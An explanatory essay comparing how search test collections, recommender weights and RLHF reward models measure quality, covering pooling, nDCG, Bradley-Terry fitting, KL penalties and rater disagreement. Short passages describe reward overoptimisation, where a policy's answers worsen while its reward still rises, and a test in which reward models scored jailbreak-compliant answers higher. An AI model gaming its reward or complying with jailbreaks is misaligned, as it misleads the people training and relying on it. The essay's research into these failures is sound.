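# What search and recommender quality measurement teaches about reward models for language model helpfulness

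## How search engines, recommenders and language model trainers score quality

Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots all choose one output from many possible ones, and their developers need a way to tell good outputs from bad. A search engine ranks documents for a query, a recommender system selects posts, films or products for a person who may not have asked for anything, and a chatbot writes an answer. In each case the target, meaning what the developers actually want, is something like lasting usefulness to the user. They can't measure that directly, so they choose a proxy that they can measure and try to raise it.

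Since the 1960s, search researchers have built their proxies for quality from the judgements of raters, people paid to grade results. Companies that run recommenders rely mostly on user actions such as clicks, likes and shares. Developers of language models train a second model, called the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. How much these developers can learn from mistakes in search and recommendation depends on how similar the three procedures are in detail.

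### Search: fixed queries and graded documents

The standard procedure for measuring quality in search research descends from indexing experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. Cleverdon fixed the documents and queries in advance and had people judge which documents answered each query. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) recounts that a team went through the entire collection by hand for the second round of experiments. The result was a test collection, which is a fixed set of queries, documents and relevance judgements. Each judgement is one rater's grade for how well one document answers one query. Building a test collection takes a lot of human work, but a program can then score any new search system against the stored judgements without asking a person again.

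The method relies on heavy simplification. It assumes that the documents and the information needs behind the queries stay fixed, which *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes as central to the approach. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) notes that it also assumes the raters have found every relevant document, which was realistic for collections of a few hundred or a few thousand documents but isn't for collections of millions.

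TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is an annual evaluation sponsored by the US government and dating from 1991. Its organisers avoided the problem by pooling. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed the idea earlier; TREC was the first to carry it out, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). Many research groups run their search systems on the same queries. The organisers take the top k documents from each system, merge the lists and give the raters only the merged pool. If fifty systems each submit their top 100, the pool contains at most 5,000 documents per query, and usually far fewer because the lists overlap. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

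Under that last rule, a later system gets no credit for finding a good document that nobody had found before. Justin Zobel concluded that the size of this disadvantage depends on how varied the pooled systems were and how deep the pools went, and that the TREC collections of his day scored outside systems fairly. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* reports the same result for neural search systems on the old TREC-8 collection, although those systems work quite differently from the ones that filled its pools. But *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST, the US standards institute behind TREC, discourages use of the collection from the 2021 Deep Learning track, because the document set had grown so large that pooling biased the results.

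Raters for the older collections marked each document as relevant or not. The 2019 edition of the same track used four grades, which Parry and colleagues list as perfectly relevant (3), highly relevant (2), related (1) and non-relevant (0). Often one rater judges all the documents for a query. A different rater would frequently have given different grades, but in experiments so far the ranking of the systems has mostly stayed the same.

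The usual way to turn such grades into a number is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a ranking for putting highly graded documents near the top. If gᵢ is the grade of the document at rank i, then

DCG = sum over ranks i of (2^gᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

If a system returns three documents with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, the first contributes (8 − 1)/log₂2 = 7. The second contributes nothing. The third contributes (4 − 1)/log₂4 = 1.5, half of what it would contribute in first place. The total is 8.5. The best order would have been 3, 2, 0, which gives 7 + 3/1.585 = 8.89, so nDCG is 8.5/8.89, or 0.96. Researchers average nDCG over all the queries in the collection and compare systems by that average, often counting only the first ten results (nDCG@10).

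Evaluators choose how much weight to give each grade. Here a perfectly relevant document counts as much as seven related ones. Some evaluators use the plain grade instead, which gives the example a score of 0.94. Because the formula divides by the score of the best possible ordering, a system can get a perfect 1.0 even if the best document for a query is merely "related", as long as it puts that document first. The score measures how well the system ordered the available documents, so a user may find nothing useful even when the score is high.

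### Recommenders: predicted actions and chosen weights

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that recommenders differ from search mainly because they often work without a query and their results are much more personal. This makes the Cranfield procedure hard to apply. A rater can decide whether a page answers a question about tax deadlines, but has little basis for deciding whether a stranger's feed should open with a cousin's holiday photos or a football clip. Recommender companies therefore rely on users' behaviour.

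The calculation has two parts. A model first estimates, for one person and one item, how likely the person is to take each of several actions: like it, reply to it, share it, hide it. The company has given each action a weight. The ranking score is the sum of the products:

score = sum over actions a of (weight of a) × (predicted probability of a)

The feed then shows the highest-scoring items first, give or take some filters.

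Twitter, now X, has published parts of its code, so outsiders can study a real case. According to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, the 2023 version counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75 retweets. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reported that X added the weights it currently uses to the public code on 13 August 2026. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists these weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link.

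As an invented example, suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like post A, a 1% chance that they will reply and a 0.2% chance that they will copy the link. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14. For post B, the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.4%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.25. B ranks higher, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, so a post does not collect points each time somebody presses a button, a misreading The Space Lab also cautions against.

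Negative reactions are weighted too, and heavily. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a running tally of X's code releases by the commentator Mick, lists "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026. A commentator's tally is not the most reliable source. At that weight, a half-percent chance that the user will press "not interested" takes 0.216 off post B's score and drops it well below post A. The same tally lists the weight at −47.52 by late September and −55.72 in a later release, when the weight for a like was 0.708. Platforms tend to change their weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*.

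Engineers can check the predictions in the score more directly than the weights. If the model predicts that 3% of users will reply, they can count the replies. They have no such test for the weights, which are judgements about value. Somebody at the company decided that a copied link should count forty times as much as a like, perhaps with the help of experiments on which weights keep people coming back. Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes, even in subscription services, where the business depends on them. It is a separate question whether clicks and likes are a decent sign of value.

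### Language models: pairs of answers and a learned score

A language model is first trained to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes an example of a large model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then rambles on about a senator, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia, as a web page might. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, a comparable model answers in two tidy sentences.

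Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that depends on people's preferences. Lambert describes the basic three-step recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on sample questions with good answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT) so that it learns to answer questions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model answer new prompts and adjust it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, which is small by later standards.

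A preference label is a record that a rater or user preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. It contains no grade. To get from such choices to a score, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each answer has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths together. If the strengths take the form e^r, this becomes

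P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Training uses the labelled pairs, one prompt at a time, and minimizes the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Reducing the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

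This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a search rater's grade of 3 is at least defined as "perfectly relevant". The preference labels also lack an absolute standard, because a rater who must choose between two poor answers picks a winner just as a rater with two excellent answers does. Similarly, a ranking can get a perfect nDCG for a query with no good documents. Both methods measure relative quality and give little information about whether an answer or document is good enough.

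In the last step the language model goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Its developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is roughly β times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3β. With β at 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 then counts as 1.7. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. If training pushes the reward model's score far enough, the answers can stop improving or get worse while the score still rises, a problem known as overoptimisation.

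The reward also applies to the answer as a whole. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, a prompt comes from a dataset, the policy writes one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Nobody has yet used the answer, for example by trying a recipe or sending an email, so later effects can influence the score only if the raters foresaw them when they made their choices.

Direct preference optimisation is a variant that adjusts the policy directly from the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. This makes training much simpler, but the preference labels are still the measure of quality, so any faults in them still affect the policy.

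### The three procedures side by side

| | Search test collection | Recommender | Language model with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Raters, often one per query | Users, through their behaviour | Raters or users who choose between answers |
| Object of the judgement | One document for one query | One item in front of one person | Two answers to one prompt |
| How labels become a score | Graded gains, discounted by rank, then an average over queries | Predicted probabilities times chosen weights, then a sum | A Bradley-Terry fit that gives each answer a number |
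| What developers optimise | The order of existing documents | The order of the feed | The policy that writes the answers, with a KL penalty |
| How errors come to light | Second raters, new collections, tests on live users | Live experiments, surveys, users who leave | New human comparisons, complaints after release |

A search engine selects from existing documents, so TREC can store judgements and reuse them for decades. A language model writes a new answer each time, and each round of training changes how it writes, so no pool of judged answers could cover everything it produces. Developers need a reward model that extrapolates from the pairs raters saw, which adds guesswork that the classic test collection doesn't involve.

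Mistakes also have different consequences. A flaw in a test collection can make researchers prefer the wrong system, but it doesn't alter any document. When a reward model overrates a trait such as length, training produces more of that trait. This difference has shrunk, though. Parry and colleagues point out that developers now train many neural rankers to imitate the output of earlier successful ones, so the preferences in an old set of judgements can carry over to new systems.

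Recommenders fall between search engines and language model trainers. They choose from existing posts, but their scores affect what live users see every day, and people who want an audience can read the published weights.

### Where preference rewards remain in 2026

Much of the recent progress in language models has come from training that needs no preference labels. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one; for code, it can run tests. Lambert and colleagues gave this method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in their 2024 work on the open model Tülu 3. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert lists it among the main areas of innovation in post-training and describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training.

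Developers still combine training on checkable answers with training on preferences, however. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1, which made the newer method famous, relied mainly on large-scale training on reasoning problems, but its last stage combined checked rewards with reward models for general preferences. In several recipes from 2026, developers train specialised models, each with a good deal of reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merge their skills into one model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists.

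It is hard to say how large a part preference tuning plays in the best-known products, because the developers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not released full details of their training. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and writes that the big laboratories increasingly use RLHF to fit a model's character to their products. This is one well-placed expert's account rather than the laboratories' own.

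A judge is still needed for questions that have no answer key. Lambert gives the example of two answers to someone who wants to sleep better. One says in a single sentence to keep regular hours, avoid late caffeine and make the bedroom dark and quiet. The other gives steps for tonight, daily habits, a simple rule to remember and advice on when to see a clinician. Both are sound, but a program that checks answers against a key can't choose between them. Which one helps more depends on who is asking and how tired they are.

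Some developers break the question into a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and reward the model for each one it meets. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions rubric scoring alongside learned reward models as an important ingredient. But someone still has to write the criteria, and a person or a model has to decide whether an answer meets one like "explains the risks clearly". Gehrmann similarly argues that rewards based on checking answers offer another way to train on problems with verifiable solutions but don't make reward models obsolete elsewhere. The experience of search and recommendation is therefore mainly relevant to training for open-ended help, and less so to training on tasks like proofs, where correctness can be checked.

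### Two research literatures that seldom cite each other

Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, asked whether the people who build reward models learn from those who spent years building automatic measures of text quality. He studied metrics for generated text, especially translation and summarisation, rather than search evaluation, so his results show only indirectly how much reward model research has drawn on search.

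He gathered papers on evaluation metrics, reward models and language models as judges, up to 300 per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. He then followed their citations, about 10,000 per field per year, and assigned each cited paper to a field by words in its title or abstract, such as "metric" or "reward". Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to another. Reward model papers cited work in their own field almost 40% of the time, and metrics papers 15 to 20%. Papers less than two years old received 62% of the citations in reward model papers, compared with 47% in metrics papers.

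Gehrmann cautions that the exact figures depend on the keywords. For example, "policy" and "reinforcement" match many general machine learning papers. There were also very few papers on language model judges in the earlier years. The gap between the fields remained when he changed the sample size.

Gehrmann then turned to RewardBench-M, a new benchmark that includes a test in which a model has to pick the better of two translations. The benchmark's creators had concluded that the hard cases in this test call for more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi on those cases. It is a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, much smaller than the language models it was compared with. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B. From English into German it got 68%, between GPT-4o's 61%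 and Aya's 69%. It did worse than the language models on translations into English, and much worse from Chinese, with 59% against 77% for GPT-4o. The old metric was competitive for only some languages, a more modest result than the paper's title might suggest, but the result does show that the benchmark's creators had left out an obvious baseline.

The second test had the opposite result. Gehrmann took 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements, and prompted several large language models to judge whether each summary was supported by its source article. The best of these models reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human raters, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric, which had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data. General models have improved since 2025. Two of the strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of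 the time, while human raters had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann thinks this suggests that the two models rely on similar features in the text.

He mentions search research in only one footnote, where he explains that he left information retrieval venues off his chart because they never drew more than 5% of the citations in any year. This is weak evidence that reward model builders neglected search research, because citations don't capture what engineers learn in one job and use in the next, and the largest laboratories publish only part of their work. But it is consistent with his other findings, and nothing in his data suggests much exchange between the people building reward models and those who had been grading search results since the Cranfield experiments.

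## What happens when raters disagree

Search researchers can tolerate a lot of disagreement between raters, because using a second rater's grades usually changes the ranking of the systems very little. They know this from having new raters regrade old collections, starting with Lesk and Salton in 1968. If the rankings had changed, decades of comparisons would have depended on who did the grading.

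Preference labels for language models also contain a lot of disagreement. Disagreement does little harm in search, but whether the same is true for language models depends on the reason.

### Grades change, rankings mostly hold

The standard reference for TREC is a NIST study, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). Voorhees took collections of news articles and had two raters besides the original one judge a sample of the documents for each query. By picking one of the three sets of judgements at random for each query, she could assemble a vast number of alternative collections, each as legitimate as the official one.

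The raters' judgements overlapped by only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the systems stayed in nearly the same order. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree, is the share of system pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Parry and colleagues list the tau from her study as 0.890, so about one pair of systems in eighteen switched order.

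Voorhees's raters saw each query with a short description and a "narrative", about 65 words on what would count as relevant. The 2019 Deep Learning collection provides only the query, about eight words long, and uses four relevance grades instead of two. Parry and colleagues therefore repeated the test on its 43 queries, with eight retrieval researchers as raters. Two of them judged each query, and each person made about 1,125 judgements.

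Overlap fell to 0.15. Merging the four grades into relevant and not relevant raised it to between 0.45 and 0.48, which means that much of the disagreement was about the degree of relevance. The order of the systems was as stable as in the older study, with a tau of 0.897.

Some of the disagreement came from the queries. Two raters read "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" in different but reasonable ways. One imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between the two conditions, so this rater rejected nearly every passage. To test how much a shared description, or narrative, would help, the team took three queries with low, medium and high agreement. Half the raters used one person's narrative and half used another's. Agreement corrected for chance was 24% higher on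 the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement one in one group, and 46% higher in the other. The team concluded that ambiguous wording in the query matters most, whichever narrative the raters use. Three queries are weak evidence for this. Comparing queries also can't separate the effect of a narrative from the effect of an easier query, so the test gives little idea of how much written guidelines can help.

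Parry and colleagues also scored the new raters as if they were a search system. They sorted the passages by the raters' average grades and compared that order with the original judgements. The order had an nDCG@10 of about 0.81, even though the raters had read the passages carefully. The 0.19 gap from a perfect score reflects differences of opinion with the original raters. The best search systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80 on this collection. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably have learned the original raters' particular opinions, and the team knows of no system that scores that high.

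Rankers that use large language models, or that learned to imitate them, changed rank the most under the new judgements. GPT-4o lost rank significantly when it reordered results from BM25, an older keyword method, but was steadier when it reordered a neural system's results. RankZephyr, which is also based on a language model, often gained rank. Parry and colleagues suspect that some of these rankers rely too heavily on the order in which they receive the documents, a fault that RankZephyr's training was meant to reduce. Even with a tau of 0.897 across all systems, a whole family of systems can shift together.

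### Why averaging protects a ranking

As an invented example, suppose system X is truly better than system Y by 0.03 nDCG, and a rater's personal opinions typically shift the measured difference on a single query up or down by 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Y scores higher on a single query about 38% of the time. Over 43 queries with independent errors, the typical error in the average shrinks to 0.1/√43, or about 0.015, and Y scores higher only about 2% of the time.

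Applying the same rater's judgements to every system on a given query also helps protect comparisons from rater disagreement. A strict rater lowers all the scores together, so much of the difference between systems remains.

Neither protection works against a shared bias among raters that favours one kind of system. If all the raters prefer long passages, a system that returns long passages gains on all 43 queries, and adding another thousand queries would not remove that gain. Search researchers have found signs of such effects. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) cites 2008 work by Bailey and colleagues in which using raters with different expertise in the task and the subject changed how systems compared.

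Individual raters' errors aren't purely random either. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) measured how consistently raters graded duplicate documents in TREC collections, such as mirrored web pages and wire stories that an agency sent out twice. Among pairs with at least one copy marked relevant, 15 to 24% got different grades, depending on the collection. Inconsistency was more common when the rater had judged more documents between the two copies. In one large web collection, the gap averaged 213 documents for inconsistent pairs and 131 for consistent ones. Similar documents seen earlier also influenced raters' judgments.

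### How much of this carries over to a reward model

Random errors cancel in preference data too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then with unlimited data the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers in the same order as the raters' average valuations. So with enough labels, a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button does little damage to the ranking.

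The proof fails when the errors depend on the answer. If raters tend to overrate confident answers, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of a score that is still too high. Search evaluation has the same weakness, so adding queries or labels doesn't fix it there either.

A reward model is also more exposed to bad judgements than a search evaluation, because developers use its scores one answer at a time. A search evaluation only needs an accurate average, so good judgements on 42 other queries can make up for wrong ones on a query about tax deadlines. But if a reward model prefers the worse of two answers about tax deadlines, training pushes the policy towards worse answers on that topic, and accurate scores for recipes don't undo that. However, each score draws on thousands of labels for other answers, so it is less erratic than one rater's opinion. This pooling also carries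 any taste the raters share over to prompts that none of them has seen.

### How often preference raters agree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That year Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness data. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

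Some recent papers report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports around 80% agreement on legal questions. Its raters used a rubric in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs.

Agreement rates depend on which pairs the raters see. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, because a choice between a strong report and an obviously weak one teaches a model little. Raters probably agree less often on pairs like these than on easy ones,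 which makes agreement rates difficult to compare across datasets.

Agreement rates can also overstate how much raters agreed, because developers often throw out disputed cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images, audio and video as well as text, dropped 15% of its samples because its raters couldn't reach a consensus. The public version of HelpSteer2, a widely used set of helpfulness ratings, also leaves out samples with high disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings for HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset called MultiPref. They counted the pairs where raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where raters expressed only ties or slight preferences. The counted pairs made up 24% of all pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, and 39% in MultiPref, which had four.

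All these figures compare one person with another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few tests of whether people agree with their own earlier judgments. Its participants compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, with a move from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had originally called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79%, and they may not be independent, since they came from only ten people.

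How often raters agree with themselves affects how to interpret every other agreement rate. If a rater's choice on a pair depends partly on chance, raters can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. When a dataset shows 75% agreement between raters, they might have many real differences of opinion, or they might repeat their own choices only about 75% of the time.

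### From a split vote to a single answer

Imagine that 100 raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 60 prefer A. If d is A's score minus B's, the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the votes is

loss = −0.6 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 × log(1 − sigmoid(d))

If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, two raters picked at random would agree only 52% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices has the smallest expected loss when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, where d is the gap between the two responses' scores. This gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this point, we can still recover the 60% from the gap.

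If developers optimise the policy without a constraint, the split disappears, and the policy produces A every time because A scores higher. It would do the same after a vote of 99 to 1, where the gap is 4.6. A KL penalty makes this less extreme. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(d/β). If the starting model writes them equally often and β is 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, the same 60–40 split as among the raters. If β is 0.1, they become about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time.

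Always writing A may be reasonable if nothing is known about the users, since it pleases 60% of them, while mixing the answers in proportion to the votes pleases only 52%. It becomes a mistake if the other 40% have something in common that the model could have asked about, or if a wrong answer harms them much more than it harms everyone else.

Many developers lose the split even earlier, because they reduce the votes to a majority label before training. The 60–40 pair then gets the same label as a unanimous one. The loss on the 60–40 pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so the pair doesn't limit the gap's size.

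Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's merged ratings, which run from 1 to 5. When the raters had agreed on the better answer, the model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers. When some raters had strongly preferred one answer and others had strongly preferred the other, it still predicted an average gap of 1.34. Training on every individual label made the predicted gaps smaller, but they still didn't clearly separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

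### Reward models as a voting system

With more than two answers, it is less obvious whose preference wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

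Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and the other forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of the raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have scored highest. The reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers collected. Many people would consider B a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But developers who use the standard method adopt this rule even if they haven't thought about it.

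The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60 raters who like A claim to rank B last, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. This matters little when paid raters have no stake in the result, but it could matter when the labels come from users who do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 students each lose 1 point of value by reading an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, while 20 students each gain 30 points by learning how to pay for college. The paragraph is worth an average of 5.2 points per student, but the students vote 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

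A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such data, however many comparisons it has. Asking raters for numerical scores would solve this in theory, if the scores reflected how much each person gains or loses. But this method also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which they warn could be dangerous in other cases.

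### Noise, real differences or no settled preference

Developers who take a majority vote or delete disputed pairs treat disagreement as noise. Some of it is noise, because raters misread answers, miss factual errors and get tired. If all disagreement had such causes, more raters and better screening would be enough to resolve it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in preference data has other causes. They read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them into ten categories, with some pairs in more than one. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of the pairs, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14%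 and 24%. On this view, the raters want different things, so a single reward inevitably favours some of them over others.

One weakness in the evidence for this view is that three of the researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A difference in length between two answers also doesn't prove that length decided the vote, or show that the same rater would make the same choice next week.

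Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take up this last problem in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of up to 100 points. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

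These are extreme cases. More generally, when the same person rated two PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. PRISM found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. It classifies 57% of these as involving content that gave people no basis for a preference, and 32% as involving opinions that the person had probably formed on the spot.

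Inconsistent raters may also bias the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of the gap in scores, because someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. These results are also about harm, and judgements of helpfulness may behave differently.

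Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who passed attention checks and vary with wording and type of content. They expect most people to have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better, so they don't claim that all preference labels are meaningless.

Each of these explanations probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but nobody knows how much. Having the same raters judge the same items twice would help to find out. Demeester and colleagues note that raters on a search dataset called FedWeb12 disagreed with each other much more than they disagreed with themselves, which suggests real differences of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated judgements of the same answers by the same person, so similar evidence for preference data is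 scarce.

### Rewards that keep a record of disagreement

If people want different things, it makes sense to keep the disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. Demeester and colleagues proposed this for search in 2015. They used documents judged by two raters to estimate how likely a random user is to find a document relevant, given one rater's grade. That probability replaces the arbitrary points that nDCG gives for each grade.

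The simplest equivalent for reward models is a soft label, which means training on "60% preferred A" instead of "A won". As the worked example shows, this keeps the gap at 0.41. But the same gap could mean that all raters find the answers nearly equal, or that two groups strongly prefer different answers.

Some researchers therefore train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without marking which was which in the model's input. When they trained it on one kind of label at a time, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. On the mixture this fell to 53%, which showed that the scores depended on something missing from the input.

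They then used the predicted range to make the reward more cautious. Given a safe answer and one that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a language model's safety training, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, since the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it used average scores.

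Zhang and colleagues' version was better at identifying which pairs people disagree about. AUROC measures the chance that a model predicts more disagreement for a random disputed pair than for a random agreed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and their version's was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

Comparisons alone, however, can't determine the scale of the scores when a model gives each answer an average score and a standard deviation. A 60% preference for A fits an average gap of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1 just as well as a gap of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. The probabilities of clearing the two bars give two equations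 for the two unknowns, the average and the standard deviation.

The tests used a small Llama model trained on MultiPref. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. A model that predicted variance scored 73.2% without the extra labels, and versions with them scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a second benchmark, one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% from ordinary training with soft labels. In reinforcement learning, the versions with extra labels stayed stable, while the majority-label model and the plain variance model soon got worse.

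These results are promising, but the comparison is uneven. The extra labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek language model, so the new method had information that the methods it was compared with lacked. Another reward model also scored the reinforcement learning results, and no people checked them.

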